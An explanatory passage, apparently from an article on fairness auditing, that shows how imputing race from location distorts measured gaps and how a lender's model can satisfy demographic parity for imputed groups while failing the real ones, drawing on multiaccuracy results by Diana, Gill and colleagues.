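| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 | $1.18 | $1.18 |

The controls are age, sex and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment. Mixing the groups alone would have shrunk every gap, but the imputed gap for Black voters was larger than the real one, with or without controls, because the errors depend on where people live. The software tends to assign people to the predominant group in their area, so the imputed label partly reflects the neighbourhood, and premiums vary by neighbourhood. The effect is probably stronger in this dataset than in most audits, since the premiums depended only on zip code, age and sex.

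Imputing group membership also affects Sharma's test. Suppose the software gives every real member of a group a 90% probability of membership and everyone else 10%. A region where 95% of people are members then appears to be only 86% members. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to compensate, but this doesn't work for zip code if the software used addresses to guess race.

### Fair for the imputed group, unfair for the real one

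A model can satisfy a fairness criterion perfectly for imputed groups and still violate it for the real ones. Suppose the lender labels everyone in the north as group 1 and everyone in the south as group 0, which is right for 80% of people. It then uses another feature to identify members of group 0 and approves 200 of them in each district. The approval rate is 20% for both imputed groups, but the lender has approved 40% of the actual members of group 0 and nobody from group 1.

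Generali Lince and colleagues note that corrections based on an imputed attribute generally fail to achieve parity. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, work out what an imputed attribute needs to succeed. For demographic parity, the imputed probabilities of group membership for the people approved must add up to the real number of group members among them, for every model the lender might choose. The district shares in the example fail this condition because they would predict 200 members of group 1 among the 400 people approved, when there are none.

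Predictions of group membership can satisfy this condition, a form of multiaccuracy, without being accurate for individuals. If the lender's features reveal nothing about group membership, giving everyone the same probability of membership satisfies it, because no model based on those features can treat the groups differently on average. More generally, the true probability of membership given all the features is enough for demographic parity. Diana and colleagues prove that it is also enough for error rates if group membership adds no information about the outcome once the features are known. That assumption fails in the district example, where members of group 1 default more often than their neighbours.

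Someone still needs real data on group membership to train such an imputation model. Diana and colleagues assume that one organisation has these data and supplies imputed probabilities to others that don't. The North Carolina study suggests a related alternative from British government work, in which a trusted third party holds the demographic data and tests a company's model without telling the company anyone's race.
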